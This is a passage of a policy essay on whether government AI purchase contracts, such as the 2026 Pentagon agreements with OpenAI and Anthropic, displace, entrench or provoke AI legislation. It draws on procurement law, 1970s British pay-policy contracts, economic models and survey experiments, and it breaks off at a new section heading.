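# Government AI Contracts as a Substitute for AI Legislation

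## How governments buy AI and what a contract can decide

Regulation by contract means setting rules of conduct through purchase agreements instead of statutes or formal regulations. The limits on the US military's use of AI in 2026 are an example. On Friday, February 27, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement with the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) covering classified networks. By the following Monday, after public criticism, the company had announced new wording on surveillance. The new text, printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought on the open market. Federal law contains no such general ban. Agencies may lawfully buy such data from brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI's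 Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

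Whether agreements like these keep legislatures from acting or push them to act depends partly on what a contract can decide, which varies with how the agency buys.

### The purchasing routes

Federal agencies most often buy AI through commercial purchases under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, much as they would buy office software. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that these purchases start from the supplier's ordinary terms, including its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its model. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the supplier has to agree and often wants something in return.

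Federal rules limit what a supplier's terms can do. The standard clause for these purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), ranks the contract's documents in case they conflict. Software licenses come fourth, below the paragraphs on disputes and payment but above the one on termination. A license term that would make the government cover the supplier's losses in violation of federal spending law is unenforceable, even if an official has clicked "I agree". Suppliers usually publish their standard terms online, but negotiated additions are harder to see because agencies seldom publish whole contracts. An outsider generally has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a supplier takes its claim to the agency's contracting officer and can then appeal to a board or to the US Court of Federal Claims.

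Agencies can also order from a schedule run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA negotiates a master agreement with each supplier and posts the supplier's prices and terms in an online catalog. Other agencies then order under that agreement and have little authority to change it. If it includes the supplier's usage policy, the ordering agency generally cannot override that policy. Because one negotiation sets the terms for many buyers, a clause that GSA has proposed for AI purchases has drawn much attention. The Contract Disputes Act applies here too, but disputes over the master terms go to GSA, not the ordering agency.

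State governments pool their buying in a similar way. Of the more than 600 state AI contracts examined in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), over four fifths came through a single cooperative program, in which one state negotiates and the others adopt the result.

Part 15 of the FAR, which governs negotiated procurements, gives agencies more room to write their own conditions than any other part of the FAR. Agencies tend to avoid it for AI because it is slow.

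Other transaction agreements are binding contracts that are not subject to the FAR. The government uses them to reach companies that would not accept the standard federal terms. NASA pioneered them after 1958, and Congress later extended the authority to defense research and then to prototypes (Department of Defense, *Other Transactions Guide*, 2023). The Pentagon used them for its first large purchases from the leading AI developers. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

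In other transaction agreements, the parties write almost all the terms themselves. The Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act are among the laws that do not apply, according to a briefing from the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2025). Officials may include, alter or leave out clauses on termination, audits, intellectual property and disputes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. The agreement itself usually sets the procedure for resolving disputes. A supplier can probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but the boards that hear ordinary contract appeals likely have no jurisdiction, according to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute. A successful prototype agreement can also lead to a production agreement without a new competition, provided the first award was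 competitive. Terms negotiated for an experiment may then become the starting point for long-term use.

Outsiders see very little of this. The news site The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get documents on the four 2025 awards. It received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the amended OpenAI agreement of February 27.

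An agency may also get a model through another company's product. Sometimes the AI is added to software the agency already licenses, as with Microsoft Copilot, and the old license governs it. To change the AI terms, the agency would have to reopen the whole deal. In other cases, a contractor builds the model into a larger system. Anthropic's Claude reached classified military networks partly through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir. In these cases, the developer's rights come from its commercial agreement with the contractor, which the public normally cannot read, and its claim in a dispute is against the contractor. Government conditions apply to the developer only through flow-down, a requirement that the main contractor impose a clause on its subcontractors.

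### Contract and statute compared

A contract binds only the parties who signed it, while a statute binds every agency and company within its scope, whoever wins the next award. The eight classified-network agreements could in principle contain eight different sets of limits. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for their full text and whether their wording was identical. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* observes that the Defense Department's demands can become de facto rules outside the military because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. However, a company with no interest in selling to the Pentagon can ignore them.

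Legislators debate a published bill in public, and an agency making a formal regulation normally has to publish a draft and take comments. A contract requires only the agreement of the parties negotiating it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated theirs in a few days. The public had some influence after the signing, though it had seen only excerpts. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter, users organized a boycott, and OpenAI went back to seek better wording.

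The department also has more power than the supplier to interpret the terms. The "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it. In practice, the department decides what is lawful at the moment of use, and the clause imposes no limit on questions that no statute addresses. OpenAI's surveillance wording adds a limit, but only on "intentional" surveillance. Unless the unpublished text defines "intentional", the parties could disagree over whether the limit covers information about Americans that turns up during another task.

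The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centered on control over interpretation. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to leaving the military's rules to one company. His objection is fair, and it is also an argument for a statute, which would take the question away from both the company and the department.

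Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The people the surveillance limit is meant to protect will rarely be able to sue over a breach, whereas a statute can give courts, inspectors or injured people a role in enforcement. A contract does give the supplier a claim it would otherwise lack. OpenAI generally could not sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its agreement.

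Suppliers can also enforce limits through engineering. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only service on which the company runs its own safety systems, including classifiers, programs that flag or block certain uses. A classifier can stop a request before any harm occurs, which a lawsuit cannot do. But if a classifier blocks a lawful use, the rest of the deal might give the department a right to demand that OpenAI remove the classifier. The published excerpts do not settle whether it does.

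### Termination and late remedies

A statute stays in force until it expires, the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The government can end a contract much more easily, through a power called termination for convenience. Under the standard commercial clause, it may cancel all or part of a contract even if the supplier is not at fault. The supplier must then stop work at once. It receives a share of the price proportional to the work done, plus reasonable charges caused by the cancellation, but it cannot recover costs it could have avoided. The clause gives the supplier no matching right to cancel. In an "other transaction" agreement, the parties may negotiate different terms or leave the power out.

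An agency can cancel a contract and buy from a competitor, which weakens usage limits. A supplier knows it may lose the contract if it insists on one, and an agency that accepts one can later end the contract to get rid of it.

Suppose an agency uses a model for surveillance or a military strike that the supplier believes the contract forbids. Under the commercial clause, the supplier must keep performing during the dispute. It submits a claim, waits for the contracting officer's decision and may then appeal, which can take months or years. By then the surveillance or strike has already happened. If the supplier wins, the remedy is usually money, which goes to the company and not to anyone the use harmed. An other transaction agreement could give the supplier a faster remedy, such as the right to suspend service during a dispute, but only if the supplier had enough bargaining power to obtain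 it.

A supplier with a contractual right to terminate can withdraw its model, but doing so ends every permitted use along with the forbidden one, and in wartime it may not work. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

Contracts can last for years even when they are easy to cancel on paper. The contracts in the collection that Kim and Kesari used ran for seven years on average. Officials also copy old wording into new agreements. Kim and Kesari classified 77% of the 3,771 provisions in their own sample of 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah as boilerplate, and only 2.4% dealt with fairness or accountability. Many public AI contracts therefore hardly address the questions an AI law would cover, so the supplier and the agency can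 do as they like on those questions until renewal.

### Four possible outcomes

Legislatures can respond to a contract in several ways, and four terms cover the ones that matter most here.

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A contract settles a question well enough that no law on it follows, or the law comes much later | Legislators drop or postpone a bill and give the contract as their reason; comparable places without such a contract legislate sooner |
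| Entrenchment | Terms agreed in a contract become costly to change, so that a later law bends to them or fails | A bill exempts existing agreements, or sponsors weaken it after agencies or suppliers point to the cost of switching |
| Codification | A legislature writes a contract rule or purchasing program into statute | The statute repeats the contract's wording or names the program, and the drafting history traces the link |
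| Backlash | A contract, or a dispute over one, prompts a legislature to act | Sponsors cite the dispute, and their bill deals with a point that had attracted little interest before it |

These outcomes can overlap. A scandal over a contract might produce a law that adopts half of the contract's terms, which would be both backlash and codification. Entrenchment is the easiest to overstate. A seven-year contract full of recycled clauses is hard to change, but that alone is vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier because switching would be too expensive, take too long or sacrifice too much capability. It becomes entrenchment in the sense used here only when a law yields to it. Backlash also requires a legislative act, so Warren's letter to Hegseth is a sign of building pressure but not yet backlash.

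### When no law follows a contract

Displacement is the hardest of the four to establish, because the evidence for it is the absence of a law. If an agency signs a contract limiting some use of AI and no law on that use exists two years later, legislators may have considered the contract sufficient. Or they may have been unable to pass a law on the subject, in which case the contract filled a gap that would have existed anyway.

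The Congressional Research Service lists two bills on military AI from the 118th Congress (2023–2024). Congress enacted neither, and it still had not legislated on the subject when the Pentagon awarded its AI contracts in July 2025. Those awards cannot have caused the earlier inaction, though they may have prolonged it.

An internal Pentagon directive has governed autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires that they be designed to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Congress has not replaced the directive, but recent defense acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the directive or waives its review, and to report each year on the weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If legislators felt that someone had already dealt with the matter, the directive is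 a likelier reason than any contract with an AI company.

Contracts with few limits and a lack of AI legislation may also have a common cause, since an administration that dislikes regulation will probably sign such contracts and oppose AI bills even if neither affects the other. The first large awards also came less than a year and a half before the end of 2026, which is a short time for a legislature. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on military AI. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put limits into the next annual defense act, so it is too early to say that contracts have displaced legislation in this case.

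The natural remedy is to compare governments that signed such contracts with similar ones that did not. This is difficult among American states because all fifty have bought AI in some form and the cooperative program has given many of them the same terms, leaving almost no unaffected group. The remaining evidence is mostly differences in when states signed and in the details of their clauses, along with any reasons legislators put on record.

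A contract can reassure legislators only if they have some idea of what is in it. A March 2026 report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that military AI has had so little transparency that it escapes meaningful legislative oversight. If the Pentagon's agreements have held back legislation, they may have done so by leaving members of Congress without the facts they would need to draft a bill. Hearings and committee reports would contain little evidence of this, and researchers looking for it would run into the same redactions.

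## Theory: why a contract might prevent, delay or shape a law

Lawyers were arguing about government contracts as a substitute for legislation long before agencies bought AI. The phrase "regulation by contract" comes from public law scholar Terence Daintith's 1979 article *Regulation by Contract: The New Prerogative*. The prerogative is the set of powers that the British Crown holds without needing Parliament's authority, and the title implied that purchasing had become one of them. The article's context was the pay policy of the 1970s, when ministers fought inflation partly by refusing government business to companies that raised wages too much.

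### Pay policy by contract in 1970s Britain

Daintith's *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy* (1982) explains why ministers could use contracts to pursue policy without a new statute. Governments influence behavior by making some choices cheaper and others more expensive. The law gives them two main ways to do this: force, which covers prohibitions, fines and taxes, and wealth, which covers grants, subsidies and purchases. Since the constitutional struggles of the seventeenth century, British governments have needed Parliament's authorization to use force. Parliament's control of spending was meant to protect taxpayers from waste, not to protect those the government deals with from oppression. The annual spending act therefore fixes how much the government may spend on each function and leaves the terms largely to ministers. A minister who wants to fine companies for large pay rises needs a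 statute, but may be able to stop buying from them without one.

The British government announced in July 1975 that it would consider compliance with pay policy when it awarded contracts. By 1977 the health department required bidders to declare that they had kept to pay limits mentioned in the Remuneration, Charges and Grants Act 1975, according to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament. But no act made losing a contract the penalty for a breach.

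In February 1978 ministers wrote the pay policy into government contracts. As Hansard (1978) records, any main contractor with work worth £5,000 or more had to promise that its pay settlements since August 1977, and any it made during the contract, would follow the policy. It also had to impose the promise on its larger direct subcontractors (a flow-down clause). The Department of Employment could demand information to check compliance. If a company persisted in a breach, the government could terminate the contract or withhold payments for higher labor costs. After a termination, the company could go to arbitration if it questioned the government's good faith. Ministers agreed to amend the wording after the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' group, complained. Employers had changed the rules through talks with ministers, much as they might have changed a bill in Parliament.

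Geoffrey Howe, who spoke for the Conservative opposition on economic policy, attacked the clauses in a debate that month. According to Hansard, he complained that the government was punishing companies for an offense that no law defined, without notice or a hearing before an independent body. High Speed Turnings, a company with 20 or 30 employees, had learned from a journalist that it was on a blacklist. Ford had settled at 12 percent, above the government's 10 percent figure, and had not been penalized. The Commons approved the clauses.

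John Cope, a Conservative backbencher, then proposed a Government Contracts Bill, which would have made it illegal to award or refuse a contract on any ground except the price and fitness of the goods or services, unless Parliament had approved the policy. In Hansard, Cope gave the example of a health department that has to turn down the cheapest hospital beds because their maker has broken the pay policy. The health budget then pays for economic policy without anyone having voted for the transfer. The House let him introduce the bill, but it never became law.

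The policy ended after the government imposed sanctions on a large company, Ford, over a 17 percent pay settlement in late 1978. The opposition forced a debate on December 13, in which James Prior argued that ministers were using powers for a purpose Parliament had never approved (Hansard). Joel Barnett, a Treasury minister, replied that the government was free to buy "as any buyer can". The government lost by 285 votes to 279 (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Counter-Inflation Policy*). The next day the prime minister, James Callaghan, told the Commons that the government would stop using these powers against private companies that broke the pay policy (Hansard, *Government Policy*).

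This backlash was limited, because Parliament stopped the practice with a resolution and did not pass a statute on what conditions ministers may attach to purchases. Stopping it took almost three and a half years, a sanction against a famous company and a government without a secure majority. Roy Hattersley, the minister who opened the December debate, listed five smaller companies that the opposition had not defended when their sanctions became public that year. AI contracts also differ from the pay clauses in that a limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons concerns the use of the product itself, whereas a supplier's wage settlements had little to do with the goods the government was buying. Cope's rule that officials should only seek the best buy would forbid the pay clauses but probably not most AI usage terms.

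### How a concession can stop a campaign

The pay policy shows why a government might choose a contract over a statute, but not why people who want a statute would give up. Economists have studied the related question of when companies can prevent regulation by restraining themselves.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard model, a three-stage game, and applies it to pollution. Companies first commit to how much pollution they will cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the cut and decide whether to organize for stricter rules, which means paying to learn about the issue and to coordinate with one another. If they organize, both sides lobby and the political process produces a rule. In the last stage, the companies produce and sell their goods.

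Suppose a law would be worth 100 to its supporters and organizing for it would cost them 30. A successful campaign would leave them 70 better off, so a concession worth 70 is enough to stop it. If the cost of organizing rises to 60, a concession worth 40 is enough. For the table below, suppose also that each unit of protection costs the companies as much as it benefits the supporters. The table leaves out the companies' own lobbying costs.

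| Cost of organizing | Concession that stops the campaign | Companies' saving compared with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, organizing is so expensive that nobody campaigns even if the companies offer nothing. When organizing is very cheap, the companies may prefer to fight, because a concession large enough to satisfy supporters would cost them nearly as much as the law.

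This example simplifies the model by treating protection after a campaign as worth 100 whether or not the companies had already conceded something. Maxwell and colleagues find that a voluntary cut makes companies lobby harder and consumers lobby less, so the law adds less. This reduction is smaller than the voluntary cut, so total protection after a campaign would be higher, perhaps 105 in the example. With an organizing cost of 30, supporters would then need a concession worth 75 to forgo a campaign.

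In this model, when companies prevent a law by offering concessions, both sides are better off than if they had fought over it. Supporters of the law get most of what they wanted and avoid the expense of a campaign. Public funding for campaigns could backfire, because companies may stop offering concessions when organizing becomes too easy. The result depends on the assumption that one side's lobbying has little effect on how much the other side gains from an extra dollar of its own lobbying. The comparison is also with a political contest rather than the best possible law, and in the model that contest produces weaker rules than would be best for society.

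Competition among companies makes concessions harder, because each would prefer that its rivals exercise the restraint that keeps regulation away. Companies acting separately can still preempt a law, but over a narrower range of organizing costs. A company that supplies AI to the government has the same problem. If it insists on a limit, it may lose the contract, while competitors that did not insist benefit from any resulting easing of political pressure.

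Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add time and activists who can boycott a company. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. The delay makes sense because a regulator who expects a company to act has a reason to wait, and the company has a reason to hold out in case the regulator never acts.

Who benefits depends on whether there is an active regulator. If there is none, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps the activists and hurts the companies. If there is one, companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation, which helps them and hurts the activists. According to the working-paper summary of Egorov and Harstad, activists in this second case start and prolong boycotts to make regulation more likely. Activists can therefore lose from private arrangements, unlike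 the supporters in the pollution model.

The boycott over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon looks more like the case with no regulator. If Congress came close to legislating, the wording that OpenAI then obtained could instead become a reason not to pass a law.

### How well the models fit government purchasing

Both models concern companies that limit themselves to avoid government rules. In procurement the government is the customer, and a law on military or police use of AI would mainly restrict the government, so the agency may gain the most from avoiding it. The agency can accept a limit in a contract, cite it when legislators ask questions, and renegotiate later. The supplier may want stricter limits than the agency does, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. An agency that gets the terms it wants by contract also has no need to ask for legislation, so a possible bill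 loses a likely supporter.

The terms also cover only the government's own use of AI. Suppose again that a general AI law is worth 100 to its supporters, and that 80 of that comes from rules for private employers, lenders and other businesses. Even a perfect government contract would give them only 20, less than the 70 needed for them to stop campaigning. If the proposed law dealt only with government use, a contract could in principle supply almost all of its value. By this reasoning, contracts are a greater threat to narrow laws on public-sector AI than to general AI legislation.

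Contracts also differ from the pollution model because an agency can usually cancel them when it likes. In the model, the voluntary cut is permanent, for example because a company has built a cleaner process into its factory. If supporters think a contractual limit has an even chance of surviving, a limit worth 70 on paper is worth only 35 to them. To stop their campaign, it would have to be worth 140 on paper, more than the law itself. Experiments would have to test whether real supporters are this careful, and legislators with crowded schedules may well accept a weaker assurance.

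Secret terms cannot reassure supporters or legislators, but they can still hold back a campaign. Part of the work of organizing is finding out how a policy affects you, so secrecy makes a campaign harder to organize and reduces the concession needed to prevent it. The result could be the bottom row of the table, in which no law follows even though no one has received a meaningful concession.

### What a contract can do to a later law

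A contract between an agency and a supplier can make a law more expensive, though it cannot stop a legislature from passing it. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* In the 1980s federal regulators wanted healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones, so they promised buyers that an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill would count toward their required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the practice. That left two of the three institutions that later sued with too little capital, and regulators seized them.

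The Court held that the government had broken its contracts and had to pay damages, but the 1989 statute remained in force. In the main opinion, Justice David Souter reasoned that the agreements put the financial risk of a rule change on the government but did not prevent Congress from making one. One of the institutions, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million.

A legislature that expects to owe suppliers compensation might weaken a law or exempt existing agreements, which would entrench those agreements. This risk looks modest for AI contracts. If an agency can terminate a contract for convenience, the supplier cannot claim the profit it expected from the remaining years. The ceilings on the Pentagon's 2025 awards do not commit it to spend those amounts. American courts also generally excuse the government when a public and general law incidentally interferes with one of its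 contracts. In *Winstar*, Justice Souter refused to apply that rule largely because the 1989 act was aimed in substantial part at the government's own promises. A ban on certain kinds of AI surveillance by any agency or company would therefore be easier to defend than a statute that singled out the Pentagon's agreements with its AI suppliers.

The "any lawful use" clause further lowers the risk of a court award. If Congress prohibits a use, that use is no longer lawful, so the clause covers less without anyone breaching it. A supplier would have a better claim if a new law removed a protection it had negotiated, for example by requiring every military supplier to drop its own usage limits. An agreement that tied "lawful" to the law on the day of signing would raise harder questions, as would an other transaction agreement without a termination right. The main financial obstacle to a new AI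 law is therefore more likely to be the cost of replacing a system than a court award.

Purchasing can also block the application of state law, through a rule called the government contractor defense. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer under state law and argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that federal interests can displace state liability law in such a case. The manufacturer of military equipment escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

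- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Congress had never enacted the government contractor defense, although contractors had lobbied for it, as Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent in Boyle v. United Technologies. Congress could abolish the defense by statute, but a state legislature could not, so a state law that made AI developers liable for harmful designs might not apply to a model built to the Pentagon's specifications.

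The defense is much weaker for a standard commercial model. In the Court's example, an agency orders a stock helicopter by model number. The government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens, so state law would still apply. Most agencies buy AI roughly this way. A developer that adapts a model to detailed military requirements would have a stronger defense, especially if officials had examined the disputed feature and approved it.

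### The case for purchasing as governance, and against it

Speed is the simplest argument for regulating by contract. British ministers announced the pay clauses on February 7, 1978, and began using them the next day. Legislatures and treaty negotiators take years, and agencies are already using AI.

Purchasing can also influence decisions that a general law may miss. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), an article by Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, focuses on design decisions. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify which training data to use or how to test a targeting model. Developers make these choices early, and changing them later is difficult and expensive. A government can influence them by putting requirements in the tender. Allenhöfer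 suggests excluding any product that fails verifiable legal criteria and giving extra credit for features such as traceability and ease of auditing.

Contracts can also bind suppliers after delivery. Because suppliers update and retrain their models, a single legal review before purchase may soon be out of date. Allenhöfer proposes terms that require manufacturers to accept repeated reviews and make any changes found necessary. If several large buyers adopted similar criteria, manufacturers might apply them to everything they sell. She still considers regulation essential, because purchasing cannot create durable and uniform standards, and she describes contracts partly as an interim measure. Her employer sells to the governments whose purchasing she wants to reform, but her support for regulation goes against the interests of a company that would prefer contracts to laws.

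Contracts work as an interim measure only if officials use them well. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) accept that purchasing can put principles into practice, but only if governments deliberately design it to do so. They warn that armed forces in a hurry may cut steps that act as safeguards. Officials also need enough technical knowledge to question whether they need a system and to test a supplier's claims, and British critics of AI purchasing doubt that many public buyers have it. Goussac and Boulanin also found it difficult to establish how governments carry out their commitments when they speed up purchasing. There is therefore little evidence so far that contracts achieve what the argument from technical detail suggests they could.

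The first objections to making policy by contract concern consent and equal treatment. Howe's objections of 1978 still largely apply. A supplier can lose business under a standard that no legislature has defined, while a larger competitor escapes. Courts offer limited help. *Government by contract issues for the private sector*, from the London barristers' group Keating Chambers, explains that when British ministers make policy through contracts with no statute behind it, a challenger cannot argue that they exceeded the powers a statute gave them. Once a contract exists, decisions under it are generally not open to judicial review, the procedure by which courts check the legality of official action. According to Hansard, Callaghan stressed that nobody had challenged the pay sanctions in court, but given these obstacles, the lack of a lawsuit was weak evidence that the sanctions were lawful.

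Daintith asked critics of such contracts to identify what they objected to: the use of spending power as a penalty, unequal treatment, the aim of the policy, or some combination. He did not conclude that the contracts are always improper. The same exercise is useful for AI. A published requirement that every bidder test its model for errors uses spending power, but it treats suppliers alike and leaves legislators free to inspect and copy it. A secret limit negotiated with one company, or a secret agreement to have no limits, is open to most of the objections.

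Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers of military AI, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. Doing so would address much of the complaint about secrecy, but it would not give the public a vote or injured people a right to sue. In the United States, it could even reduce injured people's rights, because a supplier can more easily meet the first condition of the contractor defense when an agency specifies a system precisely. The detailed contracts that reformers want may therefore need an accompanying statute to preserve liability for harm.

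## Experiments and statistical studies

A model can show that a voluntary concession might end a campaign for a law, but it takes evidence from real people to show how large the concession has to be. In experiments run between 2013 and 2018, the Stanford University researchers Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether voters, activists and government officials still wanted strict environmental rules once companies had restrained themselves (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018). The experiments did not cover government contracts, but a contractual limit on AI may have the same effect as a voluntary program, by giving people who want a law a reason to think that someone has dealt with the problem.

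### Voluntary programs and support for stricter rules

The experiments covered six possible federal rules. Five were bans: on selling bluefin tuna, on plastic food packaging, on genetically modified foods, on neonic insecticides, and on wind turbines where they might endanger birds. The sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Respondents read an argument for a rule and an argument against it, then gave their opinion, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for stronger support. They then read about a voluntary program by the affected companies and gave their opinion again.

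The researchers varied how demanding the program was and whether all or only half of the companies in the industry took part. In the deep version of the packaging program, companies raised the recycled content of their containers to at least 70 percent. In the shallow version they raised it to 30 percent, which some companies had already promised. Tuna companies agreed to stay out of either 40 or 20 percent of the waters where the fish live. Each respondent read one of the four combinations, then a second scenario with the same program but the other level of participation.

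The activists included 2,374 people who completed the survey after the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, emailed a random sample of its members, donors and email subscribers in October 2013. The other 1,722 activists had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change. A survey company supplied 1,708 adults from the general public in April 2014. In 2015 the researchers emailed 10,200 officials, including mayors, council members, legislators and their staff. Of the 923 who completed the survey, about three quarters worked in local government.

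The table shows by how many points support for the stricter rule fell, so a negative number means support rose. Each activist and official answered on three of the six issues, and the ranges cover separate estimates for the first, second and third issues they saw.

| Group | All companies, deep program | All companies, shallow program | Half the companies, either program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | 20 to 21 | 13 to 16 | 1 to 3 |
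| Petition signers | 17 to 19 | 10 to 13 | −1 to 1 |
| Government officials | 11 to 12 | 7 to 10 | −1 to 2 |

The effect depended mostly on how many companies joined. Even a shallow program lowered activists' support by at least 10 points when every company joined, but a deep program had almost no effect when only half did. The general public also responded more to industry-wide programs, but did not distinguish between deep and shallow ones.

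The order of the scenarios partly explains why half-industry programs had a weak effect. Audubon supporters who read about a half-industry program before seeing an industry-wide version lowered their support by 6 points if the program was deep and by 3 if it was shallow. Those who had just read the industry-wide version did not lower their support in response to the half-industry one. People who hear about a single AI contract usually have no industry-wide version in mind, so the 6- and 3-point drops are probably better estimates of how they would respond.

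To find out how much participation was enough, the researchers surveyed 608 more officials in October 2016 and set the share of companies taking part at 50, 55, 75, 95 or 100 percent. Support fell by 4 points or less at 50 and 55 percent, by 4 or 5 at 75 percent, by 7 to 11 at 95 percent and by 12 to 16 at 100 percent. The effect was therefore considerably smaller when a few companies stayed out. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published version, they wrote that it was strongest when all companies joined, which fits the figures better.

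Malhotra (2019) simulated how such shifts could affect politics. People who favored regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent with a shallow industry-wide program, and 4 percent with a deep one. These percentages depend on how the simulations convert opinions into political strength. Still, the drop to 16 percent is large for a program designed to be modest, and Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing, meaning environmental promises with little substance, may work.

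The team assigned scenarios at random, so differences in the answers can be attributed to the scenarios rather than to differences between the respondents. To check whether asking for people's opinions twice had distorted the results, the team recruited about 4,000 adults online in March 2018 and asked only some of them for an opinion before the scenario. The effects were nearly the same either way.

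The answers were still opinions that people gave minutes after reading about an imaginary program, so they do not show whether an activist would stop campaigning or an official would drop a bill a year later. Only 9 percent of the officials emailed in 2015 responded. Respondents also had to suppose that the companies had agreed to the steps and carried them out, which gave them little reason to wonder whether the companies would keep their word. People who know how easily an agency can cancel an AI contract might be harder to reassure than the experiments suggest.

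The results imply that an AI contract with one developer would do little to reduce demand for a law, especially if competitors had accepted looser terms. A standard clause in every agency's AI purchases could reduce demand much more, even if it required little of suppliers. This is less comforting than the economists' models, in which supporters of a law weigh how much protection a concession gives them, because many of Malhotra's respondents paid more attention to how many companies had joined.

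### When a company's change raises support for a law

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) suggests that voluntary changes announced by companies can instead increase support for legislation, although the effect depends on a person's political orientation. Its two studies tested whether a company's adoption of a politically disputed practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, changed public support for a law requiring it. Adoption might reduce support by leading people to think the private sector was handling the problem, or increase it by alerting them to a problem that needed a law. Dana and Nadler add that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they inform the public about an issue.

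Both findings can hold because the proposed laws were different. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, a description of the project behind the studies, illustrates it with the question of whether McDonald's customers become more likely to support a law against cages if the company stops selling eggs from caged hens. Such a law would require every company to do what McDonald's has already done. The company's decision suggests that the change is affordable, and a law would prevent competitors from undercutting it. In Malhotra's experiments, the government rule was always stricter than the voluntary program. For example, a person who is content with recycled plastic no longer has much reason to support a ban on plastic containers.

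The number of participating companies also matters, because a law could still change what other companies do when McDonald's acts alone, while an industry-wide program leaves no holdouts. Malhotra's design also could not detect people becoming aware of a problem, because everyone, including those who never heard about a voluntary program, read the case for government action before giving an opinion.

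This suggests that an AI contract could build support for a bill that codifies its terms and weaken support for a stricter one. For example, a senator who wanted to extend OpenAI's limit on tracking Americans with purchased data to every supplier could argue that the Pentagon had already accepted it. But if the senator wanted to stop agencies from buying such data altogether, colleagues could point to the contract as a milder solution.

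### AI companies' promises

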